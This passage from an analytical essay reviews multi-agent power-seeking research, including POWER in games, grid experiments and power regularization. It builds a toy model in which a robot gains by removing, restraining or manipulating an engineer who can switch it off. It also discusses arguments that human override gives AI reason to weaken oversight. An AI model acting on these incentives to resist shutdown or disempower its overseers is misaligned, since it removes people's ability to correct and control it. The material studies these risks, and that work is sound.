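Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't compromise. If one friend insists on anchovies, another can be sure of a pizza without them only if the first friend lacks the power to prevent it. He leaves open the formal question of when an agent that seeks power for itself would also tend to disempower others.

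## A human and an AI on a grid: whether one agent's options come at another's expense

None of the models so far can settle the question Tarsney leaves open, because each has only one decision-maker. Other researchers have studied models with two or more decision-makers, first in one-shot games and then on small grids.

### When one player's gain is another's loss

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the POWER measure from a single agent to the players of a game. Each player privately draws a goal, and then all of them act at once. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect if it chose the best action for its goal while the others kept to their current strategies, averaged over the goals it might have:

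POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)], with the maximum taken over player i's actions aᵢ

Here tᵢ is player i's goal, σ is the full set of strategies, σ₋ᵢ is the set of strategies of everyone except player i, and f is player i's expected reward.

Their theorem is about *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total *c*. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where every player's strategy is already a best response to the others. This is because each player's best action earns at least as much as the action it actually takes. The actual rewards add up to *c*, so the rewards from the players' best actions add up to at least *c*.

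Suppose Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann gets 1 if the sides match, and Bob gets 1 if they differ, so *c* is 1.

| Ann's strategy | Bob's strategy | Ann's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always heads | Tosses the coin | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Tosses the coin | Tosses the coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When Ann starts tossing her coin, her own POWER stays at 1/2, but Bob's falls from 1 to 1/2 because he can no longer exploit her habit. Bob has two possible moves both before and after the change, so counting his options would not show the loss.

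Stavrianos and Turner propose more generally that in games with several players, one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense, and more so as the players get better. They call this principle *power-scarcity*. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, found it odd that total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that total POWER really does fall as players improve, because players who make fewer mistakes leave the others less to exploit.

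A human and an AI will rarely have exactly opposed goals, and outside constant-sum games the principle is a conjecture. At the other extreme, Stavrianos and Turner suspect that players with identical rewards all have the maximum possible POWER. This requires at least that the players coordinate well. If two friends who want to meet both prefer café A to café B, but each expects the other at B, neither can do better than go to B. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), looked for a measure of how aligned the players of any game are, but didn't manage to connect it to power-scarcity. Turner has since added a note to the original post, raising much the same objection about reward functions that he raised against his single-agent theorem.

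### A human who learns first and an AI that learns second

Goals that are neither identical nor opposed are the subject of experiments by Edouard Harris and Simon Suo. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, describe the largest of them. Two agents, a "human" and an "AI", move around a grid. A *joint state* records where both of them are, and each agent has its own reward for every joint state, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The procedure has four steps:

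1. The AI moves at random while the human learns the best policy for its own reward function, as if the AI were part of nature.
2. The researchers freeze the human's policy.
3. The AI learns the best policy for its own reward function against the frozen human.
4. The researchers calculate how much each agent can expect from every joint state, and average this over many pairs of reward functions.

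The order reflects an assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behaviour would seem fixed by comparison. It also avoids a mathematical problem. If both agents optimised against each other, their POWER would depend on which Nash equilibrium they reached, and a game can have several.

Harris and Suo calculate each agent's POWER with the single-agent formula, but they define V, the value of a state, differently for each agent. The AI's V is the most that any policy could earn against the frozen human policy, while the human's V is what that frozen policy earns against the optimised AI, even though a different human policy might now earn more.

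Two correlations summarise each experiment. The first, β, is the correlation between the agents' rewards, so it is 1 if they have identical goals and 0 if their goals are independent. The second, α, is the correlation between their POWERs across all the joint states. A negative α means that joint states that are good for one agent, averaged over its possible goals, tend to be bad for the other.

### Nine cells

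The smallest grid has three rows of three cells, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. The agents can stand in the same cell and pass through each other.

When both agents have the same goal, the human's POWER rises with the AI's options as well as the human's own. It is highest when the AI is in the centre, lower when the AI is at an edge and lowest when it is in a corner. The AI's position matters slightly more than the human's. With the human in a corner and the AI in the centre, the human's POWER is 0.9206, against 0.9139 when they swap places. The two agents collect the same rewards at the same time, so their POWER is always equal and α has to be 1.

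With independent goals, the human still has the most POWER in the centre, but its POWER now falls as the AI's options grow. The AI also has the most POWER in the centre, and the human's position barely affects it. Across the 81 joint states, α is about −0.5. The agents' goals are unrelated, but their rankings of positions conflict, a pattern Harris and Suo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

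They also tried goals in between, giving the agents identical rewards with probability β and independent ones otherwise. The conflict disappeared at a β of about 0.2. That figure depends heavily on this way of mixing the goals, so it isn't an estimate of how much alignment a real AI would need. The agents' rewards can also be highly correlated overall while the AI's best states are among the human's worst, and an optimising AI would head for those states.

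### Why the AI's freedom costs the human anything

The two agents are in conflict even though they can walk through each other, because rewards are assigned to joint states of the human and the AI. When the AI moves one cell, the human's reward for each cell around the human changes.

The effect is easy to calculate in a one-step version. Suppose only the next step counts, the human can move to either of two cells, and all rewards are independent and uniform. The human doesn't know where the AI will go, so it picks the cell with the higher average reward across the AI's possible moves. The AI knows the human's frozen policy, so it can pick the best joint state available.

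| Moves open to the AI | Human's expected reward | AI's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.595 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.573 | 0.833 |

The more moves the AI has, the closer both of the human's averages come to 1/2, and the less the human gains from choosing between them. The same averaging made gambles less likely than sure outcomes to be best for Gallow's random agents. In Ashby's terms, the AI is a source of disturbances, and the human has to respond before seeing them. If the AI shared the human's goal, a second move for the AI would instead raise the human's expected reward from 0.667 to 0.783.

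The human can lose out even if the AI isn't working against them. If the two agents' goals are independent, the AI's choice is effectively random from the human's point of view, and in the one-step version an AI that moved at random would harm the human exactly as much. Over longer periods, the human also does worse because they learned their policy alongside an agent that moved at random but now face one that plans.

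The calculation also explains why the human's position matters little to the AI. Harris and Suo attribute this to the AI's ability to exploit the human's fixed, deterministic policy. However many moves the human has, the AI can predict which one the human will make, so the human's options add no uncertainty.

If each agent cared only about its own cell, there would be no conflict on this grid. The human's POWER would depend only on the human's position and the AI's only on the AI's, so α would be exactly zero. The result depends on what people and AIs care about. For example, a housemate's greater freedom to move things hurts someone who wants a shared kitchen arranged in a certain way, but not someone who only wants to get to her own desk. The same is true of Turner and colleagues' theorem, which assigns rewards to complete states of the world, so almost every goal it counts is partly about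 where other people are and what they are doing.

### A maze in which the agents can block each other

The larger experiment uses a maze of 31 cells with junctions, corridors and dead ends, and all the goals are independent. If the agents can share a cell, there are 961 joint states. Harris and Suo then added a rule that two agents can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 joint states and lets one agent block the other.

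| Agents | α if they can share a cell | α if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The new rule, which stops the agents from sharing a cell, makes the conflict milder when they are short-sighted. Both lose nearby options when they stand next to each other, so both benefit from keeping apart. In one comparison, the human stays in place while the AI is either in the corridor cell beside it or at a junction. When the agents can share a cell, the human's POWER is 0.680 with the AI in the corridor and 0.653 with the AI at the junction. Under the new rule, the figures are 0.640 and 0.651, so the human is slightly better off with the AI at the junction.

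These differences are small. Under the original rule, moving the AI from the corridor to the junction lowers the human's POWER by about 4%. The correlation of −0.54 measures how consistently positions that are good for one agent are bad for the other, not how much POWER either could lose.

The rule makes the conflict worse among far-sighted agents because the maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right. If the human is inside and the AI is close enough to the exit, the AI can trap the human there. The AI's POWER is highest in exactly these joint states, while the human's is relatively low. Harris and Suo were surprised by how abruptly this effect appeared as they made the agents more far-sighted. When γ was below about 0.9, the AI gained no visible advantage from being able to block the exit.

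The AI gains from being able to trap the human because it has preferences about the human's position as well as its own. Suppose the AI can settle in any of three cells, and the human will settle outside the corridor if it can get out. The AI can then choose among three joint states, and its expected reward is 3/4. If it can also trap the human, it can choose among six, and its expected reward rises to 6/7. For half of its possible goals, the best of the six has the human stuck in the corridor, and for the other half the AI leaves the exit clear. The AI doesn't need to dislike the human or see it as a threat. If the human were gone altogether, the AI would have only its own three cells to choose from.

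### What the agents could not do

The AI can physically affect the human only by standing in a cell that the human wants to enter. Neither agent can damage, disable or kill the other, or take anything from it, so these experiments are evidence of a conflict over positions, not of an incentive to eliminate anyone. Each AI pursues one particular reward function rather than POWER, and the researchers work out afterwards which positions would have been good on average. It is reasonable to infer that such agents would compete for those positions, but nobody observed them doing so.

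The experiments keep the human's behavior fixed. A real person who got trapped once would avoid the corridor next time, so the experiments probably exaggerate what the human loses. But they may also understate the AI's interest in restricting the human, because a person who adapts is harder to predict. The one-step table applies equally with the roles reversed. An AI that has two moves and can't tell which of five the human will make can expect only 0.573, while one that faces a human with a single move can expect 0.667. An AI in that position would therefore gain by limiting what the human can do, though better prediction would weaken this particular motive.

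Both agents also have complete information about the grid, and the AI in effect knows the human's policy. One reader of the experiments imagined two agents who want exactly the same house built but don't fully understand each other. Each might reason that if it died, the house could go wrong, so it might start protecting itself and gathering resources, and end up fighting the other over them. Harris and Suo agreed that one can learn little about such cases from their model. The finding that identical goals remove all conflict therefore applies to agents who already fully understand each other.

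Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They note that real rewards are sparser than uniform random ones, and that early tests gave rather different results when the AI began with a fixed routine instead of random moves. Gladstone AI, the company where they did the work, has released the code as POWERplay so others can reproduce the figures and try different assumptions.

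### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI can cause a similar conflict even if its only purpose is to give someone more options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put three agents on a grid: a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes to clear or block the way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's *empowerment*, measured as how much information a person's actions carry about the state of the world some steps later. The assistant doesn't need to know what the user wants, and the bystander's empowerment plays no part in its training.

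They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids. They counted any fall, however small, so these figures measure how common the harm is but not how serious. The assistant's objective made a large difference even on identical layouts, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

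Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. They call a move a *local tradeoff* if it raises the user's present and future empowerment while lowering the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant makes 20 more such moves than the reference assistant, counting later moves for less, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.1 bits. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits, and ends up worse off overall unless it gains that much from the assistant's other moves. The theorem does little more than add up losses and gains, and the paper's experiments are more informative.

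Their measure does capture something that a count of reachable states would miss. Suppose a door opens when a bystander presses a button, and an assistant reprograms it to open every ten minutes whether or not anyone presses the button. The door still varies between open and closed as much as before, and the bystander can still go through it. But the button no longer has any effect, so none of that variation comes from the bystander's choices.

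### Limiting the power that others have over an agent

Designers may also want agents that depend less on one another. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, worry about teams in which a single faulty or hostile member could ruin the result for everyone. They define one agent's power over another as the amount by which it could reduce the other's total reward if it acted as harmfully as possible for one time step. They then train each agent to maximise

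reward from the task − λ × (power that others have over it)

where λ sets how much the agent gives up for safety. In one of their examples an agent can earn 3 in a way that lets its partner take all of it away, or earn 2 securely. The risky choice is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent plays safe if λ is above 1/3. Li and Dennis prove that however large λ is, the agents always have some set of strategies in which each is making the best trade-off given what the others do.

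Their main tests use a cooking game in which two agents can each use a private pot or a closer, shared one, where either can spoil the other's soup. In a variant with chemicals, one wrong ingredient causes an explosion, with a penalty of 100,000 points. Agents trained only on the task scored 104.7 on average, but each could harm the other, with possible damage averaging about 140,000 points to one agent and 242,000 to the other. With the better of the two training methods that Li and Dennis propose, the score fell by about a tenth, to 94.2, and each agent's power over the other fell to less than 140. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024) builds on the same measure for agents that communicate.

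In this kitchen, an agent protects itself by relying less on its partner, which leaves the partner free to cook as it likes. But the formula rewards low exposure however the agent achieves it. An agent that could lock its partner out of the shared pot would reduce the partner's power over it just as effectively, and could keep using that pot, which is faster.

### Whose variety?

The claim that power-seeking agents preserve variety therefore has to specify whose variety they preserve. In the corridor example, the ability to trap the human doubles the number of joint states the AI can reach, from three to six. When the AI uses that ability, the human can no longer choose between staying in the corridor and leaving. An observer who measured only the AI's options would conclude that the AI had kept more of the world's possibilities open.

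Giving the AI the human's goals removes the conflict over POWER, but it doesn't guarantee that the human keeps making choices. On the nine-cell grid with identical goals, the human had more POWER when she was in a corner and the AI was in the centre than when their positions were swapped. The human's POWER measures how well things turn out by her standards, whoever brings that about. A person whose AI did everything as she wished could have very high POWER while contributing almost no variety herself.

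## Another actor who can close off options: remove, restrain or leave alone

On the grids, an AI could block or trap a human but never remove one. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents gather resources at others' expense, but they extrapolate this from their results on shutdown and don't prove it. They also mention earlier experiments with two-player games, in which agents that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved like adversaries and agents that maximised it were helpful. Both kinds of agent targeted the human player's power, so the experiments don't show what an agent would do if it sought power only for itself.

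In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Gallow quotes, Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. He writes that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, "if possible, to eliminate potential threats". He adds that people might be such threats and are certainly physical resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model covers the motive to take resources, but the motive to eliminate threats is different because it depends on what people might do to the agent, what they do for it and how hard they are to stop.

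### A robot, an engineer and seven end states

A small model, invented here for illustration, can show how these factors interact. Suppose a robot can settle permanently in any of four rooms. An engineer can unlock two more, but with probability *p* she permanently switches the robot off first. Nothing else can switch it off. There are therefore seven end states: four open rooms, two locked rooms and "off". Only the end state determines the robot's reward, and each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Before the engineer acts, the robot can remove her without losing any reward or risking failure.

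If the robot removes her, it gets the best of four rewards, which averages 4/5. If it leaves her alone, it gets the best of six rewards with probability 1 − *p* and the reward for being off with probability *p*, which averages

(1 − p) · 6/7 + p · 1/2

The two averages are equal at *p* = 0.16. The share of goals that favour removal follows a different pattern:

| Chance *p* that she switches it off | Average reward if it leaves her alone | Average reward if it removes her | Goals for which removal is better |
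|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.854 | 0.800 | 58% |
| 0.05 | 0.839 | 0.800 | 60% |
| 0.16 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 65% |
| 0.50 | 0.679 | 0.800 | 75% |

At *p* = 0.05, leaving the engineer alone is better on average, but removing her is better for most goals. If the highest of the seven rewards belongs to an open room, the robot doesn't need her help, and she can only prevent it from getting there. This is the case for 4/7 of goals, or 57%, however small *p* is. That figure doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, because if the seven rewards all differ, the highest belongs to an open room in 4/7 of their permutations. Removing her is also better for a further few per cent of goals, under which the best room is locked but an open one is almost as good.

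Removal also reduces the robot's own choice from six rooms to four, or from 2.6 bits to 2. A robot that only wanted as many options as possible would therefore accept a small risk to keep the engineer. Most of the robots in the model remove her because they already know which option they want and don't need the others.

In this model, the robot does as well by moving somewhere the engineer can't follow as by killing her, since either way it has the same four rooms and the same safety.

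### Why the average and the majority disagree

The goals that favour removal gain very little from it, while those that favour keeping the engineer would lose much more. At *p* = 0.05 the average effects are:

| Where the highest reward is | Share of goals | Average change in reward from removing her |
|---|---|---|
| An open room | 4/7 | +0.022 |
| A locked room | 2/7 | −0.153 |
| Off | 1/7 | −0.056 |

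A robot that prefers an open room avoids a 5% risk of a loss that averages 0.44. A robot that prefers a locked room would certainly lose its first choice. A robot that most prefers to be off would lose its only chance of being off. Weighted by their shares, the three figures add up to −0.039, which is 0.800 minus 0.839.

The example of the hub and the direct railway line had the same structure. Turner and colleagues describe the difference there as one between a mean and a median, because POWER depends on average value, while the share of goals doesn't depend on how much each goal gains or loses.

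The two measures also apply to different agents. An agent that will learn its goal only later has to choose by the average over its possible goals, so at *p* = 0.05 it keeps the engineer. An agent that already knows its goal considers only that goal. If a factory made a thousand robots with random known goals, about 600 of them would remove her. A theorem could therefore correctly show that keeping other people around gives higher average POWER, even though most of the individual agents it covered would do better without them.

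### Costs, failed attempts and restraint

The majority for removal depends heavily on removal carrying no penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, no goal gains more than *p* from removing the engineer, because she takes something away only when she presses the button. At *p* = 0.05, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to make every robot leave her alone, and a penalty of 0.007 is enough to end the majority.

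The chance of failure matters in the same way. If a failed attempt always leads to shutdown, a robot whose best room is open should try to remove the engineer only if the attempt is less likely to fail than she is to switch the robot off anyway. If she would switch it off 5% of the time, a plan that fails 10% of the time raises its chance of shutdown. A robot whose best room is locked has even less reason to try. However, some of the robots whose favorite outcome is being off would attack the engineer to provoke her into switching them off. *The Veto Variable* cites theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that similarly imply that patient agents will often try to either prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button.

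The robot might also be able to restrain the engineer, for example by covering its button. If this cuts *p* from 0.05 to 0.01 and she still unlocks the two rooms, the robot's average reward rises to 0.854, which is higher than if it left her alone or removed her. For the 4/7 of goals with an open room as their first choice, removing her without difficulty is still slightly better than covering the button, but the advantage now averages only 0.004 and never exceeds 0.01, so a small difficulty in removing her would outweigh it.

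A cover that worked perfectly would eliminate removal's advantage. The robot could then reach all six rooms safely, so restraint and removal would be equally good for two thirds of goals, and restraint would be better for the other third.

This result depends on the engineer still helping. If she unlocked only one room in response to the cover, the robot would average 0.83. If she refused to unlock either, it would average 0.797, slightly less than it would average by removing her. Restraint therefore suits an agent best when people's help doesn't depend on their goodwill, or when they don't notice or mind the restraint.

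### What people add

The engineer's contribution also affects the result. The table below keeps the four open rooms and changes the number she can unlock:

| Rooms she can unlock | Goals for removal when *p* is close to 0 | Goals for removal at *p* = 0.05 | *p* at which the averages are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 68% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 57% | 60% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 44% | 49% | 0.23 |
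| 8 | 31% | 37% | 0.29 |

If she can unlock as many rooms as the robot already has, keeping her is better for most goals as long as *p* is below about 0.07. If she can't unlock any, every robot does better without her, except those whose goals rank being off highest.

These shares have the same weakness as the counts in Dreamland. If the robot could arrange the furniture in each open room in a hundred ways and cared about the arrangement, it would have 400 end states of its own, and two locked rooms would hardly matter. The table shows which way people's contribution shifts the result, but we can't use it to estimate how many real agents would want people gone.

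Gallow suggests that people may add many choices to an agent's future, because other agents who deliberate tend to force more decisions on us. A future without people might therefore contain very few choices. This is his reply to the argument that an agent would have more choices without people because they threaten its survival. He makes a similar point about an agent's desire to keep its goals. People who might change those goals are a lasting threat to them, but people may also help the agent achieve them, depending on what the goals are.

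However, an agent can have more decisions to make without having better outcomes within reach. A blackmailer gives a shopkeeper a new decision, whether to pay or lose the shop, but leaves the shopkeeper worse off. The engineer's rooms protect her because the robot might want one of them and can't open it alone. Gallow's argument is therefore strongest for agents whose goals involve other people, such as beating them at games or trading with them, and weakest for an agent that wants paperclips.

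His framework supports a second, stronger reply. In the model above, the robot cares only about which room it ends up in. Gallow's agents can also care about how they got there, so "removed the engineer and settled in the first room" and "left her alone and settled in the first room" can have different values. If we draw these values independently, the robot chooses between getting the best of four outcomes with her removed and probably getting the best of six with her still there. Removal is then better for only 40% of goals when *p* is close to zero and 45% when *p* is 0.05. It is better for most goals only when *p* is above about 0.10.

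So the conclusion that most agents would remove the other actor when the risk is low depends partly on the agents not caring how they reach their goals. A machine that values only the number of paperclips wouldn't care. A system trained on human judgments about how to behave may care about its methods, but that doesn't guarantee that it would prefer to leave people alone.

People may also be worth keeping because an agent could learn from them. On this view, becoming more intelligent means finding patterns in the world, and an agent can't find new ones by running simulations based on what it already knows. Human civilisation may be the richest source of unfamiliar patterns within reach. An agent can't be sure which patterns it will need, perhaps in a contest with another AI, so destroying humanity would mean losing data it might need. Interfering with people would also spoil the data, so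 the agent might prefer to watch from a distance, much as people sterilise Mars probes to avoid contaminating the planet.

Even if the argument's premises are right, an agent that wants a stream of surprises may have better sources than a free and flourishing humanity. It might breed organisms, build a chaotic machine or force people to produce new ideas. It could also keep detailed records and only a few thousand people. The value of further observation would probably fall as the agent learned more, just as most of the benefit of waiting came from the first few options. The argument also gives self-preservation priority over learning, so it applies only after the agent has dealt with any threat from people. It therefore supports restraining people more than it supports leaving them with power over the agent.

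### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Thorstad objects that even a sound argument about shutdown wouldn't establish the conclusion people draw from it. He cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe, in which an incentive to seek power isn't sufficient by itself. Carlsmith's first premises are that powerful AI agents become possible and affordable, that people have strong incentives to build them, and that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. The remaining premises are that some of the misaligned systems seek power over people, that this grows into the full disempowerment of humanity, and that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

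Thorstad separates three claims that could support the step about seeking power:

1. Some things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

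Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues support a different premise, that an AI pursuing goals which would disempower humanity is likely to resist shutdown. That premise addresses the objection that we could simply switch off such an AI, but it doesn't explain why the AI would try to disempower anyone. Thorstad calls this "premise shifting".

He considers two ways to close the gap. The first is to argue that keeping options open requires taking as many resources as possible, partly so that people can't use them to close off the agent's options. He replies that an agent could value its options, as people do, without causing a catastrophe to protect them. The second is to argue that the theorem already shows agents seek power. But power in the theorem means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent might seek that position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save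 whales.

The model with the engineer is a partial reply. A robot that only wants to sit in a particular room has no wish to disempower her, but it gains by removing her because she might switch it off. The risk of shutdown can therefore create a motive to act against someone, as well as strengthen an existing one. But disempowering humanity goes far beyond removing one engineer. To extend the argument that far, we'd have to show that many people could stop the agent and that it couldn't protect itself more easily by hiding, by leaving or by restraining a few of them.

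Thorstad's point about bank robbery also holds, and the model shows how little concern for people might be enough to protect them. Suppose the robot values the engineer's safety at 0.05, on the same scale as its rewards. At *p* = 0.05 it never removes her, whichever room it prefers. But if we multiply the rewards by 100 and leave the value of her safety unchanged, that value is too small to protect her in most cases. Thorstad distinguishes the danger that an agent cares far too little about human disempowerment from the danger that it cares a reasonable amount but values its other goals so highly that they outweigh this concern.

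He doubts that training will produce either failure on a catastrophic scale. As evidence, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds, but this is weak evidence about what a system would do when acting for itself and expecting someone to stop it.

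### Why states don't always destroy their rivals

The philosopher Rory Svarc compares AIs to states, which seek power and have conflicting goals but don't usually destroy one another. States may also give at least modest weight to foreigners' welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this comparison in their replies to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI. They agree that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to seek anyone's extinction.

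But they think that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which requires the two sides to have comparable power. People might be unable to damage a vastly more powerful AI enough to deter it. In the model, deterrence works by making removal damaging to whoever attempts it or likely to fail, and a large advantage in power would reduce both the damage and the chance of failure. They also think that over thousands of years, even states pose a serious risk of causing extinction.

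An agent close to the absolute power that Tarsney describes would have little to fear from people, so it would gain little safety by removing them. The danger may be greater earlier, when the agent is strong enough to attack successfully but people can still stop it.

Cappelen and colleagues add that the strength of the motive depends on how people treat AIs. If people constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals, a desire for self-preservation is more likely to lead to catastrophe. They divide the question into three parts: how likely an AI is to seek power and survival, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. In the model, harsh treatment means a high *p*, or a locked door that the engineer never opens. Rarely shutting systems down, and keeping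 promises to them, would weaken the motive to remove people without changing the AI's goals. The obvious drawback is that people need to be able to shut down a dangerous system.

The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests that aligned AIs might also protect people by restraining misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as another way humanity could survive. If aligned and misaligned AIs bargained over resources, the aligned ones could secure a share for people, whereas a single misaligned AI might leave people nothing. But the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, a misaligned AI might find it easy to destroy humanity despite opposition, and aligning an AI might leave it weaker than its rivals.

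Cappelen and colleagues are more doubtful about a future in which AIs keep people alive but very poor. They ask why AIs that reduced people to subsistence while competing for resources would stop there. The answer depends on whether people still contribute anything. In the model, restraining the engineer is worth 0.054 more on average than removing her, so a robot that didn't yet know its goal would keep her if feeding and sheltering her reduced this value by less than 0.054. If the robot could open the two locked rooms itself, it would lose this reason to feed her.

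### Human override as a standing cost

*The Veto Variable*, a preprint by Aaron Kingsley Clark, makes a more general case that people's power over an AI gives it a reason to act against that power. If people override the AI with probability *v*, and it expects to lose *L* when they do, the expected cost is

d = v × L

With a 5% chance of losing 0.8, *d* is 0.04. The preprint's central claim is that people's willingness to intervene lowers the expected success of a very wide range of goals. The robot with a preferred open room is a simple case in which *v* is the chance that the engineer presses the button and *L* is the difference between the two rewards.

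Clark doesn't conclude that an AI would remove people. It could also accept the risk, make itself so useful that people hesitated to stop it, or influence their decisions. Each response has a price. In slightly simplified notation, the net gain from trying to remove people is

q(d − s) − c − r(d′ − d)

Here *q* is the chance of success, *s* is the value of what people supply and *c* is the cost of the attempt. The last term covers failure: *r* is the chance of provoking an intervention that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and *d′* is the loss if that occurs. Take *d* = 0.04, *d′* = 0.9 and *c* = 0, and suppose that every failure provokes an intervention:

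| Chance of failure | What people supply, *s* | Net gain from attempting removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.040 |
| 1% | 0 | +0.031 |
| 10% | 0 | −0.050 |
| 1% | 0.1 | −0.068 |

Removing people is attractive only to an AI that is very likely to succeed and can manage without the electricity, hardware and maintenance they provide. Clark accepts that we can't make a prediction from an incentive whose size we don't know. He also notes that an AI's dependence on humanity protects humanity at large better than it protects the people in charge of the off switch, because locking out a few operators needn't interrupt the power supply.

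The claim covers only an AI that neither learns anything from an override nor expects people to catch its mistakes. Clark calls such an agent's goal "settled". In the model, the engineer's decision to press the button is unrelated to the robot's rewards, so pressing it can hurt but not help a robot whose best room is already open.

Suppose instead that the robot would choose the wrong room 10% of the time without her, that a wrong choice is as bad for the robot as being switched off, and that she would catch every mistake. If she also switches it off needlessly 5% of the time, the robot is better off keeping her. An AI that is unsure of its goal can have a similar reason to defer to people if they tend to intervene when it is about to do something it would reject if it knew its true goal.

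This seems only to postpone the problem if AI systems become more reliable than their overseers. As the robot's error rate falls below 5%, or as the engineer gets worse at spotting its errors, the robot has more reason to take away her override. People can keep an override useful for correcting errors by getting better at judging when to use it, but they can't rely on an AI continuing to need their help.

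### When the goal includes human welfare

An AI whose goal requires people to live well can't achieve it by killing them, but *The Veto Variable* argues that it may still have a reason to weaken their control over it. A few operators, companies and regulators usually hold the override, and they may use it because of legal liability or political pressure even when the AI is doing what it should.

Suppose an AI aims to maximise the total welfare of a million people, and 100 of them can override it. It expects their interventions to reduce the welfare it could otherwise produce by 1%. Even if manipulating these overseers destroyed all of their own welfare, the total would fall by only 0.01%. If the manipulation works and does no other harm, it therefore leaves total welfare higher than if the AI had let them intervene. The loss to the overseers would cancel the gain only if they made up at least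 1% of the population, or 10,000 people.

The best reply is that such an AI has too narrow an idea of welfare. If people are worse off whenever an unaccountable power governs them, all one million lose something, not just the 100. The AI could also treat manipulation as forbidden whatever the benefits. Clark accepts that either view blocks his argument. He worries that designers tend to train systems on what they can measure, and people's control over their own future is hard to measure.

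He also separates manipulation from trust. People may stop using an override because they can see what an AI is doing and approve of it, in which case they can use it again if they change their minds. Or they may stop because the AI has misled them or disrupted their ability to act together. People rarely intervene in either case, so someone who only watched the off switch couldn't tell the two apart. Measuring the world's variety wouldn't reveal much either, since a million people might go on choosing their jobs, friends and homes as before and lose only the choice of whether to stop the AI.

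## Trained agents: experiments that rewarded predictability, options or survival

The robot and the engineer exist only in a calculation, but researchers have also trained agents in games and simulations, where we can see what they do to the objects and characters around them. Some experiments rewarded an agent for keeping its world predictable. Others rewarded it for having options, or for increasing or reducing another player's options. A more recent study gave language models no goal and put them in a simulated world where they could starve.

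In the experiments on predictability and options, the researchers usually rewarded the agent for the behavior they were studying. The experiments show what an agent does when it is rewarded for a predictable world, but not whether an agent with a different reward would also try to make its world predictable. One result about an assistant that could freeze a bystander comes closer to testing this.

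### Rewarding predictability

Many earlier researchers who trained agents without a task rewarded them for finding novelty. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded predictability instead. They argued that the real world produces plenty of surprises by itself, so keeping things stable may be the harder skill. Their example is a robot that builds a shelter against the weather.

Their agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has met so far in the current episode. Its reward for reaching a new state is

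r(sₜ) = log pₜ₋₁(sₜ)

where pₜ₋₁(sₜ) is the probability that the model gave to that state beforehand. An agent that maximises this reward keeps the *entropy* of its states low. Entropy measures how widely the states are spread. If all of them are equally likely, it equals the logarithm of their number, which is Ashby's logarithmic variety, and it is lower if a few states occur much more often than the rest. The agent therefore gets its reward for low realised variety, at least in whatever its state description includes.

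In a small version of Tetris, the model records how often each cell of the board has been full. Suppose a cell has been full in one of the last ten states. If it stays empty, it adds log 0.9, or −0.11, to the reward, and if it fills, it adds log 0.1, or −2.30. A cell that has been full half the time adds −0.69 either way, and one that never changes adds 0. The reward would therefore be highest if the board never changed. Since pieces keep falling, the agent gets closest to this by clearing rows as fast as they fill. After training, it played almost perfectly and matched an agent that Berseth and colleagues had rewarded for not losing. Agents that sought novelty built new patterns of blocks and did worse as training went on.

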